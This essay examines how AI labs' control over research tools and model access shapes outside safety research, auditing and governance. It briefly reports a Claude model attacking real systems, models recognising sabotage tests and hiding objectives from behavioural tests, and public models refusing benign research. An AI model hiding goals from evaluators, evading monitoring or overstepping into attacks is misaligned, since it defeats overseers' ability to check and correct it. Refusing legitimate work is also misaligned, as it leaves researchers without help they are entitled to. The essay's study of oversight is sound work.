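- The date when the lab first used the tool, and any decision to release a model in which it played a part.
- Known failures, including models on which the tool didn't work.

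## Judging the effect on research agendas and academic independence

Within months of Anthropic's release of its NLA code, outsiders were training and testing their own NLAs. That was good for research on NLAs, but some of those people might otherwise have worked on something Anthropic had not thought of. A lab that shares a tool affects what other people study, even if it never interferes with a result. Early access could strengthen this effect because the lab also chooses who gets the tool first.

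### Four ways access could shape research

Early access can determine who publishes first. Nanda's team had results from Qwen ready on the day the J-lens paper came out, though one case proves little. If labs were creating a favoured group, the same few researchers would publish the earliest papers after each release, and those papers would get more citations than later ones of similar quality.

A tool can also steer researchers towards the questions it can answer. In the usage pilot, Claude answered questions about one conversation at a time, which suits a study of what people ask for but not a study of whether they rely on Claude more after a year. Moller argues in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* that company influence mostly works this way, by affecting which questions seem worth asking, and rarely through false results. To test for steering, someone could compare groups'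 topics before and after they got access, and do the same for similar groups that never had it. The proposals that groups dropped would be better evidence, but researchers rarely publish those.

Reluctance to criticise is the hardest effect to detect, because people who keep quiet leave no record. METR was unusually frank in admitting that its need for good relationships influenced one of its reports. Other evidence could come from anonymous surveys of partners, comparisons of invited and uninvited reviews of the same tool, and checks on whether labs invite their critics back. The harshest tests of NLAs came from people using the public versions, but those people also had months for testing, so this doesn't show that invited reviewers would have been gentler.

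Finally, access can draw people into the labs, for example through fellowships. Ayonrinde led the work on the J++ lens through the Anthropic Fellows Program and wrote it up with Lindsey, one of the original lens's developers. An outsider with only a draft can't work that closely with a tool's developers.

Hiring is another way labs could influence outside research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists Bilal Chughtai as a member of Apollo Research. By December of that year, he was a co-author of a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. A footnote in the 2025 paper indicates that at least one author joined Anthropic after doing the work. Moves like these are normal in a small field, and labs have good reasons to hire people who know it well. They would be a problem if people who hoped for a job avoided topics that might annoy the lab.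 Researchers could check for this by comparing what people publish before and after they apply.

Even counting the moves is difficult. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists Anthropic as Shone's affiliation, although Shone did the work as a fellow. Someone counting affiliations would classify the paper as company research, but would miss the connection to the company in anything a fellow published after leaving.

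### The Meta studies of the 2020 US election

Nobody appears to have measured how early access to AI safety tools affects research agendas or academic independence. The best comparison is a partnership between Meta and 17 outside academics, who studied how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election.

The design had many safeguards. Facebook (2020) announced that the researchers would register their plans and hypotheses in advance and publish in open-access journals. It would ask participants for explicit consent, and it planned to release de-identified data so that others could check the results. The academics took no money from the company. Joshua Tucker, a politics professor at New York University who co-chaired the group, told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was crucial to their independence. Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison,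 to observe the whole process and comment on it publicly.

In one experiment, the team gave randomly chosen Facebook users a feed that showed the newest posts first, instead of the usual feed, which an algorithm sorts. The first papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Changes to the algorithms greatly affected what people saw and how much they engaged with it, but didn't shift their political attitudes, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*

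The observer called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking" in a passage from *Science* quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. But he didn't want future partnerships to copy the arrangement, because the academics had only "independence by permission".

The observer objected mainly to Meta's control over the choices made before the analysis. Meta held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. In the university's *Does social media polarize voters?*, the observer recounts that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Although the academics say they had the final word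 on the conclusions, and the observer considered the work trustworthy, the first results the public heard about were the ones Meta had expected to be harmless.

Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that the key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that academics who had produced the studies disagreed with the company's account of them. Meta stressed in its announcement, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), that the academics had been unpaid and fully independent.

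The partnership also gave a small group a long head start. Five of the 17 academics were faculty or alumni of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, according to the school's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. The group was still publishing papers almost five years after the election (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025).

### The dispute over changes during the study

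A more serious problem emerged later, which was that Meta had changed the control condition during the experiment with the newest-first feed. The control was Meta's ordinary feed. While the experiment ran, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to that feed to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on the experiment didn't report these changes, according to Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

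The paper reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues examined the year around the experiment using a different dataset and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from 3 November, election day, until early March 2021.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose untrustworthy content made up 10% of the newest-first feed and, given the 41% gap the paper reported, 5.9% of the ordinary one. If the emergency changes cut the ordinary feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share without them would have been 5.9 / 0.76 ≈ 7.8%, and the gap would have been 22%. If the changes worked only from 3 November, about 51 of the 91 days, the gap without them would have been about 32%. Either way, the ordinary feed would still have shown less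 untrustworthy content, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

These figures are only illustrative because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. A surge of false claims after the election could also mean the changes had a larger effect than 24%. The original authors had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but readers who didn't know that the system had changed during the study could easily take that as a routine caveat.

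An article from the London School of Economics says that the researchers didn't know about the changes when they wrote the paper. If that is right, preregistration couldn't have helped, because it committed the researchers to a plan but didn't commit Meta to keeping its feed the same. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could, in principle, temporarily improve its algorithm because it knew it was being studied. They don't accuse Meta of doing so, and the changes had an obvious purpose unrelated to the study.

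Bagchi and colleagues also needed Meta's data to find the problem. They got it through a data-sharing agreement, but Meta neither funded nor reviewed their study. When they wrote in 2024, Meta hadn't updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could have used it to check a study of a later election. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies, and that regulators should make companies measure and disclose their own effects.

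AI labs often change their products. If Anthropic tightens Claude's safeguards or rewrites its standing instructions partway through the period covered by an outside group's sample of conversations, the group might attribute the resulting change to users. Outside researchers should ask the lab for a dated list of changes to the model, its instructions and its safeguards during the study, and publish the list with their results.

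### How common industry ties are

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. These figures are lower bounds because they exclude funding that papers did not acknowledge. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of the papers.

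From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers met the researchers' threshold for high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. Company funding may have made these papers better or more visible, but companies may also have funded people whose work other researchers would have cited anyway.

Broader definitions give higher figures. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, though it doesn't treat a conflict as a problem in itself. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of top-journal papers on AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. They also cite an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry.

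None of these studies shows whether the ties changed what people worked on. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) comes closer, though it covers a different field. Half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, most of them undisclosed. A small group of scientists with long-lasting industry relationships accounted for the pattern. Research with industry ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features.

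Steering would produce this pattern, but researchers who already prefer to study individual users may also be more willing to work with a platform, and the platform may be more willing to work with them. To tell these explanations apart in AI safety, a researcher would need to know who had early access to which tools, who asked and was refused, and what each group was working on beforehand. Labs could publish most of this information with the applicants' permission.

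### Do outside researchers follow the labs?

Interpretability is a good place to look for agenda-following, because two of the leading lab teams have recently changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven co-authors explain that Google DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models because its own progress and other people's had been disappointing. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and checks its progress with "proxy tasks", such as working out the hidden goal of a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. It tries simple methods first, like prompting the model or reading its chain of thought.

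The main mistake the team describes is its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild an activation from a few features. But nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. When the team tried SAEs on practical tasks, the results were often poor. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

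On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team's main aim had been to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. As part of that work, the team investigates why Claude did something it shouldn't have, including in the recent incidents where it attacked real systems.

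The timing doesn't show that Anthropic followed Google DeepMind. Both teams point to how much more capable models have become, so they may have reached similar conclusions separately. But Google DeepMind's team dates its early work on SAEs from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Anthropic, and the team needed no special access to take up the idea. Anyone measuring the effect of early access would have to separate it from the ordinary influence of people reading an exciting paper and trying the method.

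Outside researchers do use the labs' tools, including the J-lens and the NLAs. Shone and Dunlap, for example, used J-lens readings to help choose which neurons (the individual units of a network) to study. But nobody appears to have measured how much outside interpretability research uses lab tools, or whether that share rises after a release. Even a long list of follow-up papers can't show how a release affected research agendas, because it leaves out what those researchers would have done otherwise.

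Earlier work on SAEs kept some of its value after the labs changed direction. Google DeepMind released the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 only 18 days after its post. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, still called SAEs "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates – June 2026*. Google DeepMind's team also thinks researchers' skills carry over to other problems. A student whose thesis depends on fully decomposing a model may still have a harder time finding a job or a sympathetic reviewer, though there seems to be no data on what has happened to such students.

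Some researchers doubt that understanding a model requires an SAE. Shone and Dunlap used a model's own neurons, which need no extra training. On open-weight models, the neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that much of the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. That evidence was the main reason for training SAEs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and admits to having believed the older view too.

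If Cammarata is right, a large part of the field spent years on a method it didn't need, which is the main danger of everyone following the same few teams. But both challenges came from people close to the labs. Shone was an Anthropic fellow, and Cammarata, who is at Goodfire, used to work at OpenAI. Being close to a lab clearly doesn't stop people from questioning its methods, though it may affect whose criticism gets attention.

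Outsiders also disagree about the pragmatic turn. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than prompting a model, yet people judge them by whether they beat prompting on some score, and that this favors research that raises the score even if nobody understands the model any better. A commenter under Google DeepMind's post similarly worried that thinking so much about impact would steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. The team replies that curiosity-driven work is fine if researchers limit the time they spend on it and then test the result on a proxy task. The team's own year of work on SAEs is a good argument for this approach.

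The new priorities may suit universities less well than the old ones. One commenter thought the approach particularly suited a large lab like Google DeepMind, which has the resources to work through a series of impressive tasks. A professor doesn't need permission to study how a small open-weight model adds numbers, but would need Anthropic's records and Claude's activations to find out why Claude attacked a real company's systems. If outside researchers follow the labs towards problems like this, they will need the labs' permission more often.

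### What outsiders gain

Many university groups would have no such tool if a lab didn't share its own. Few could have trained the Gemma Scope 2 collection or an NLA for a large model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained NLAs and their code, people with much less computing power could test the method and show where it fails. Using a lab's tool narrows a group's choices in one way, but it also lets the group ask questions it couldn't have asked before.

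Access can also widen the range of questions people ask about a lab's data. Oxford's study, for example, looks at how people feel while they use Claude. Anthropic may have had little reason to design such a study, and an unflattering answer would have been awkward for the company.

Outside researchers also influence the labs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey drew on the R-lens for the J++ lens, and UK AISI's work changed Petri. Google DeepMind's team says that people in academia and the wider safety community helped it reach its new approach. Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems had authors from Harvard, MIT, King's College London and several nonprofits as well as from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the labs didn't write the field's agenda alone.

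These arguments are strong, but most of them support releasing tools to everyone. The R-lens and the tests of the NLAs depended on public code. If a lab will soon release a tool, early access adds a head start and a chance to influence the design, and a careful group may decide that these aren't worth a restrictive agreement. But usage data and the internals of closed models may never be made public, so a study on the lab's terms may be the only one anyone can do. That makes some loss of independence easier to justify.

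### Fully open models

Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) lets researchers study models without asking a lab for access. On 30 November 2026, it released Olmicro, five small language models built to the same design. Other developers often release only a model's final weights, but Ai2 also published versions saved throughout training, the code, the logs and its test results. Researchers can trace when a model learned something, or go back to an earlier version and train it differently from there. Ai2 says that independent researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to investigate where models' reasoning comes from.

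Ai2 releases these materials to everyone on the same day, and nobody has to worry about being invited back. It still influences what people study, since researchers will choose questions they can answer with them. But it has no say in who uses the models or what they write.

The main limitation of Olmicro's models is their small size, between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The smallest models that Nanda's team and others tried gave quite different results from large ones. A model that small is unlikely to recognise a subtle safety test or plan an attack on another company's computers. Researchers also can't use open models to learn what people do with Claude, or why one of OpenAI's training runs went wrong.

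One sensible approach is to develop a method in public and take it into a lab later. Transluce's founding letter described such a plan, in which it would build open tools, let outsiders test them on open-weight models, and then work with labs to bring their internal assessments up to the same standard. Transluce is now inside OpenAI, and readers will be able to judge its work there partly by comparing it with the methods it published earlier.

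### How to judge a partnership

Journals should ask for more than a list of funders. The Meta academics took no money, but the company still controlled the data and influenced which papers came first. A useful statement would be something like this:

> The lab gave us the tool on 1 March, ran our questions on its own servers and paid for the computing. It could ask for changes for privacy or confidentiality reasons. It asked for two, and we made both. It told us of one change to the model during the study. One of us was a fellow at the lab in 2025.

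Editors should ask reviewers the same questions, since undisclosed ties were also common among reviewers and editors of social media research. A missing statement is a bad sign. So is one that says only that the lab "had no influence on the results", because the lab may have influenced the choice of question, the data or the date of publication.

A funder can look at how much of a group's work depends on one lab. A second project on open-weight models and the money to pay for its own computing are good signs, because the group can then refuse bad terms. The funder could also pay another group that lacks access to repeat whatever parts of the study it can. If a proposal only makes sense with the lab's tool, the funder should ask which question the group would have chosen if the tool didn't exist. In a good answer, the group explains why the tool suits a question it already had.

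Departments should also make sure that students don't join projects whose terms would delay their theses, and that each student can write at least one chapter without the lab. Supervisors should tell their students about any fellowship, consulting work or job offer from the lab, because students may otherwise not realise why a supervisor dislikes a particular topic.

The partner's record is also worth checking. If a group has published findings the lab disliked and the lab worked with it again, that is better evidence of independence than any promise in a contract. A group that has published no unwelcome findings may have had none to report, especially if it has done only one study. But if five or six studies have all suited the lab, a department should ask for the original plans to see which questions the group dropped.

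## Taking the decision out of the lab's hands

Funders and departments can turn down a bad partnership but can't make a lab offer a better one. In nearly every arrangement described so far, the lab chose who got access and could have refused everyone. A nonprofit that maintains the software or a government that requires outside audits could take over part of that decision.

### Petri's move to a nonprofit

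Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026 so that the tool would stay independent of any AI lab and people across the industry would trust its results. Anthropic compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. At Meridian Labs, Petri joined Inspect, the framework it runs on, and Scout, which analyses transcripts.

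The main benefit is that Anthropic no longer decides alone what Petri measures. If Claude did badly on a new test, Anthropic couldn't quietly drop that test from the next public version. Other labs may also be more willing to use Petri and suggest changes to it now that a competitor no longer runs it.

How much this helps depends on who funds and governs Meridian Labs, and Anthropic's announcement covers neither. A nonprofit that got most of its money from one lab, or relied on that lab's engineers to write its code, would have the same reasons as any trusted partner to avoid annoying the lab. Anyone who wants to rely on Petri's neutrality should ask Meridian Labs who funds it and who can approve changes to the built-in tests.

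Anthropic may also use a different version of Petri on new Claude models, since the announcement doesn't commit it to running Meridian's public one. It could add private seeds, rewrite the judge's instructions or use an unreleased model as the auditor. Private seeds are a good idea, because public ones can end up in training data and teach a model what the test looks like. But with any of these changes, "we tested it with Petri" could describe a test that no outsider can run. A lab could address this by naming the version it used, saying how many private seeds it added and reporting the results on the public seeds separately.

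Releasing the code would achieve less for the J-lens and Anthropic Insights, which also need Claude's activations or users' conversations. The lab won't hand those over, so outsiders need another way to work with them.

### Testing a model without taking it away

One way is to use a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine. Suppose an outsider wants to repeat the experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude. It could work like this:

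1. The outsider and Anthropic agree on the program that will run and on what it may output.
2. Anthropic supplies Claude's weights in encrypted form, and the outsider does the same with the test questions.
3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Both sides check that it matches the program they agreed on, then release their decryption keys to the enclave.
4. The program makes the swaps and outputs only Claude's answers.

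This arrangement hides the weights from the outsider and the questions from Anthropic. The output is also too small to contain the model's weights, though it can still reveal some technical details. If Claude could choose each one-token answer from 250,000 tokens, an answer would carry at most 18 bits, so 50 answers would come to about 110 bytes. The weights of a model the size of Qwen 3.6 27B take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

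Hiding the questions from labs would also enforce the "non-logging guarantees" that UK AISI currently has to ask them for. Brundage and colleagues point out that regulators already run their own test facilities for medical devices and car emissions.

Enclaves suit fixed tests better than exploration. Nanda's team discovered Qwen's "interpretative meta-tokens" because it noticed odd words in the lens's output and followed them up. A researcher who had to agree on every output in advance might never have seen them. Outside researchers also need to know that the weights in the enclave belong to the model the lab sells. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking this with statistical signatures, which compare the behaviour of the model in the enclave with that of the model on sale.

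Labs have put much less of this into practice than the technology allows, even though researchers now largely agree that secure facilities would permit closer scrutiny with little loss of security. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tested its system with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia H100 chips, but as of January 2026 only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves need all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient at large computations.

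Simpler methods are available now. Companies considering a merger often use "clean teams", people who see the other side's secrets but stay out of any decision where those secrets would give them an advantage. Goodfire could keep the staff it sends to OpenAI away from any work involving Anthropic, one of Goodfire's investors. However, a lab can refuse to join any of these schemes, and someone still has to decide how much access each check needs.

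### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues try to answer that question with four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). Each level includes the access from the levels below it. The costs are very rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chains of thought, token scores and removable safety filters; a few internal documents | Practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; already possible |
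| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training logs and data; computing records; staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
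| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading AI systems and say the most advanced companies should reach the second soon. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would be too short for the second level. Apollo's four months might be long enough, but its scope is much narrower than a company-wide audit.

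The levels also affect which of the lab's tools an auditor would need. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the lab's evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described, which is hard to do without the lab's software and test cases. They also examine the model's internals for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. At AAL-3, auditors do comprehensive interpretability research, so they would have a strong case for using the NLA that Anthropic built for Claude, or for getting enough computing power to train another one.

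The independence requirements for auditors also get stricter. By AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", like the US board that oversees accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would do more than any change in access to stop labs from choosing lenient auditors.

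A standard like this gives outsiders something specific to ask for and makes it harder for a lab to describe a three-week test as a full audit. But it can't force a lab to accept an audit, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a poorly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than people.

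### What passing a behavioural test can prove

Even a generous agreement may give auditors the wrong kind of evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and policies increasingly rely on claims about what a model lacks, such as a hidden objective. Most outside testers see only behaviour. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same results as a model without one.

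A little probability makes the argument clearer. When a model passes a test, the odds that it has a hidden objective change like this:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | hidden objective) / P(pass | no hidden objective)

In the earlier example of models that sabotage research, the fraction was 0.2, so a pass cut the risk from 10% to 2.2%. But if the saboteurs recognise every test and always pass, the fraction is 1 and a pass leaves the risk at 10%.

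"Cannot verify" is right if it means "cannot prove", but most behavioural tests still provide some evidence because real models don't hide perfectly. Models may get better at hiding, since they could already recognise UK AISI's sabotage tests when asked.

Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that each law or policy implicitly assumes with the access that independent testers routinely get, and call the difference the "audit gap". They find a gap in all seven of the laws and policies they examine most closely. They rate the gap in California's SB-53, a law on the most advanced models, as one that current tools can't close. These ratings depend on their own reading of what each text assumes. They also based their view of testers' access on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before METR and others began working inside the labs.

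They would limit the weight that laws give to behavioural evidence and add evidence from inside the model. Testers could use linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), copy activations from one run into another to see what changes, and compare a model before and after training. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

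That is impressive, but false alarms would be a problem in real use. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of deceptive responses would flag about 11, only one of them deceptive. A model might also deceive in a way the probe's training examples didn't cover. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap alone, and the many false claims in NLA descriptions support them. Still, people outside the labs need access to activations to find out how well these methods work on the leading closed models.

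### Equal access for outside researchers

A more ambitious proposal is to give outside safety researchers the same models that lab employees use. The summer 2026 essay *Model access for third-parties* calls this "model access parity" and argues that it could be worth more than making outside organisations ten times larger.

The argument covers using AI to do research as well as studying it. If AI speeds up research and improves at an increasing rate, the same delay puts outsiders further behind each year. The essay uses figures from a forecasting model in which the best internal AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while an AI three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the speedups are 84 times and 9 times. According to the essay, this probably overstates the difference, since much safety work would benefit less than software research. The forecast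 is also very speculative, but outsiders could fall behind even if the growth were far slower.

The essay lists five ways a gap could open, from the most to the least serious:

- The lab never releases its best model.
- It releases the model months after its own staff start using it.
- The public version refuses work that the internal one would do.
- Outsiders can't afford enough use, or run into rate limits.
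- Only employees can train the model further for their own tasks.

Some readers thought the essay underestimated the third of these, refusals. One commented that safeguards against hacking had been a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another kept getting refusals from Claude Fable, a public Claude model, while doing strategy research that involved only reviewing documents and thinking through arguments.

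For interpretability, the fifth item matters more than the essay suggests. As one commenter pointed out, people who study models need to train them further and see their internals, while people who only use them for work mostly need good answers. With Claude's activations, an outside group could build its own J-lens for Claude and would have much less need for Anthropic's, though it still couldn't study usage data.

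The obvious objection is security. Every outside group with access is another target for spies and hackers, and an interface for training a model could reveal trade secrets or help someone remove its safeguards. A commenter replied that the risk needn't rise much if there were a fifth as many outsiders with access as employees. That depends on how well the outsiders protect their accounts. If 1,000 employees and 200 outsiders were equally easy to hack, the outsiders would add 20% to the risk, but if the outsiders were five times easier to hack, they would double it. Small research groups rarely have a lab's security team, so to be as secure as employees they would probably have to use laptops issued by the lab or work on site.

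Cost is the other main objection. The essay predicts that the best models will become more expensive, but argues that philanthropists could pay if labs charged outsiders no markup. It suggests that donors invest in computing companies, so that their funds grow when computing becomes more expensive. That might work for the largest nonprofits. A university group would still need a grant, and a lab short of chips would have to turn away customers to make room for outside researchers.

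Parity also does not settle who counts as an outside safety researcher. The essay's list includes evaluators, grantmakers, academic labs and forecasters, but not the general public. If the labs approved the applicants themselves, they would still be choosing trusted partners, though more of them than before.

Evaluators don't always reveal what access they have, and outsiders can't ask for equal terms if they don't know what the terms are. In the discussion under the essay, one person defended this silence on the grounds that other groups would badger the labs for the same treatment. Another objected to "making labs arguments for them". The objection is stronger, because ignoring a request takes a lab almost no effort.

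### What laws and public commitments require

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can meet its requirement for "appropriate" access by matching "best practice" or "the state of the art", or by using "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret the state of the art as grey-box access and substantial information, but a company could reasonably argue for less.

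California's SB-1047 bill would have been stricter, requiring third parties to judge whether models were safe, but the governor vetoed it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, SB-53 replaced that requirement with disclosure and rapid reporting of incidents. More rules may follow. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), also from the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers recent state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. But outside researchers can't enforce a bill that hasn't passed.

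The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everything. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

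The accord itself had no dates, so the companies and the administration agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, in the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

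The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring one on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. Each company also chooses its own auditor. When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in October, it cited the accord and also named Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators. It was in early talks with Hugging Face too. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

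*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter test of independence. Evaluators should have full editorial control, and their pay shouldn't depend on their findings. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them or do other significant business with them. Accenture would fail the last condition because it has large business deals with Anthropic. The letter also calls on companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. The accord would be much more useful if the companies wrote these conditions into the contracts they sign this month.

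None of these rules or commitments appears to require a lab to share its research tools with outsiders, before or after release. They cover models, the controls on them and information about them. A tool might be covered indirectly if the lab relies on it as a control. For instance, if a lab uses a J-lens to monitor its models for deception, an auditor assessing whether the monitoring works would need to test the lens. That wouldn't help a university group that wants to study the lens for its own reasons.

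If a lab cites a tool's results when it decides to release a model, its auditor should be able to run the same version of the tool on the same model. That requirement would cover the most important cases. Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 three months before outsiders could download any version. Under this rule, an auditor could have checked the NLAs' error rate on Claude itself before the model's release.
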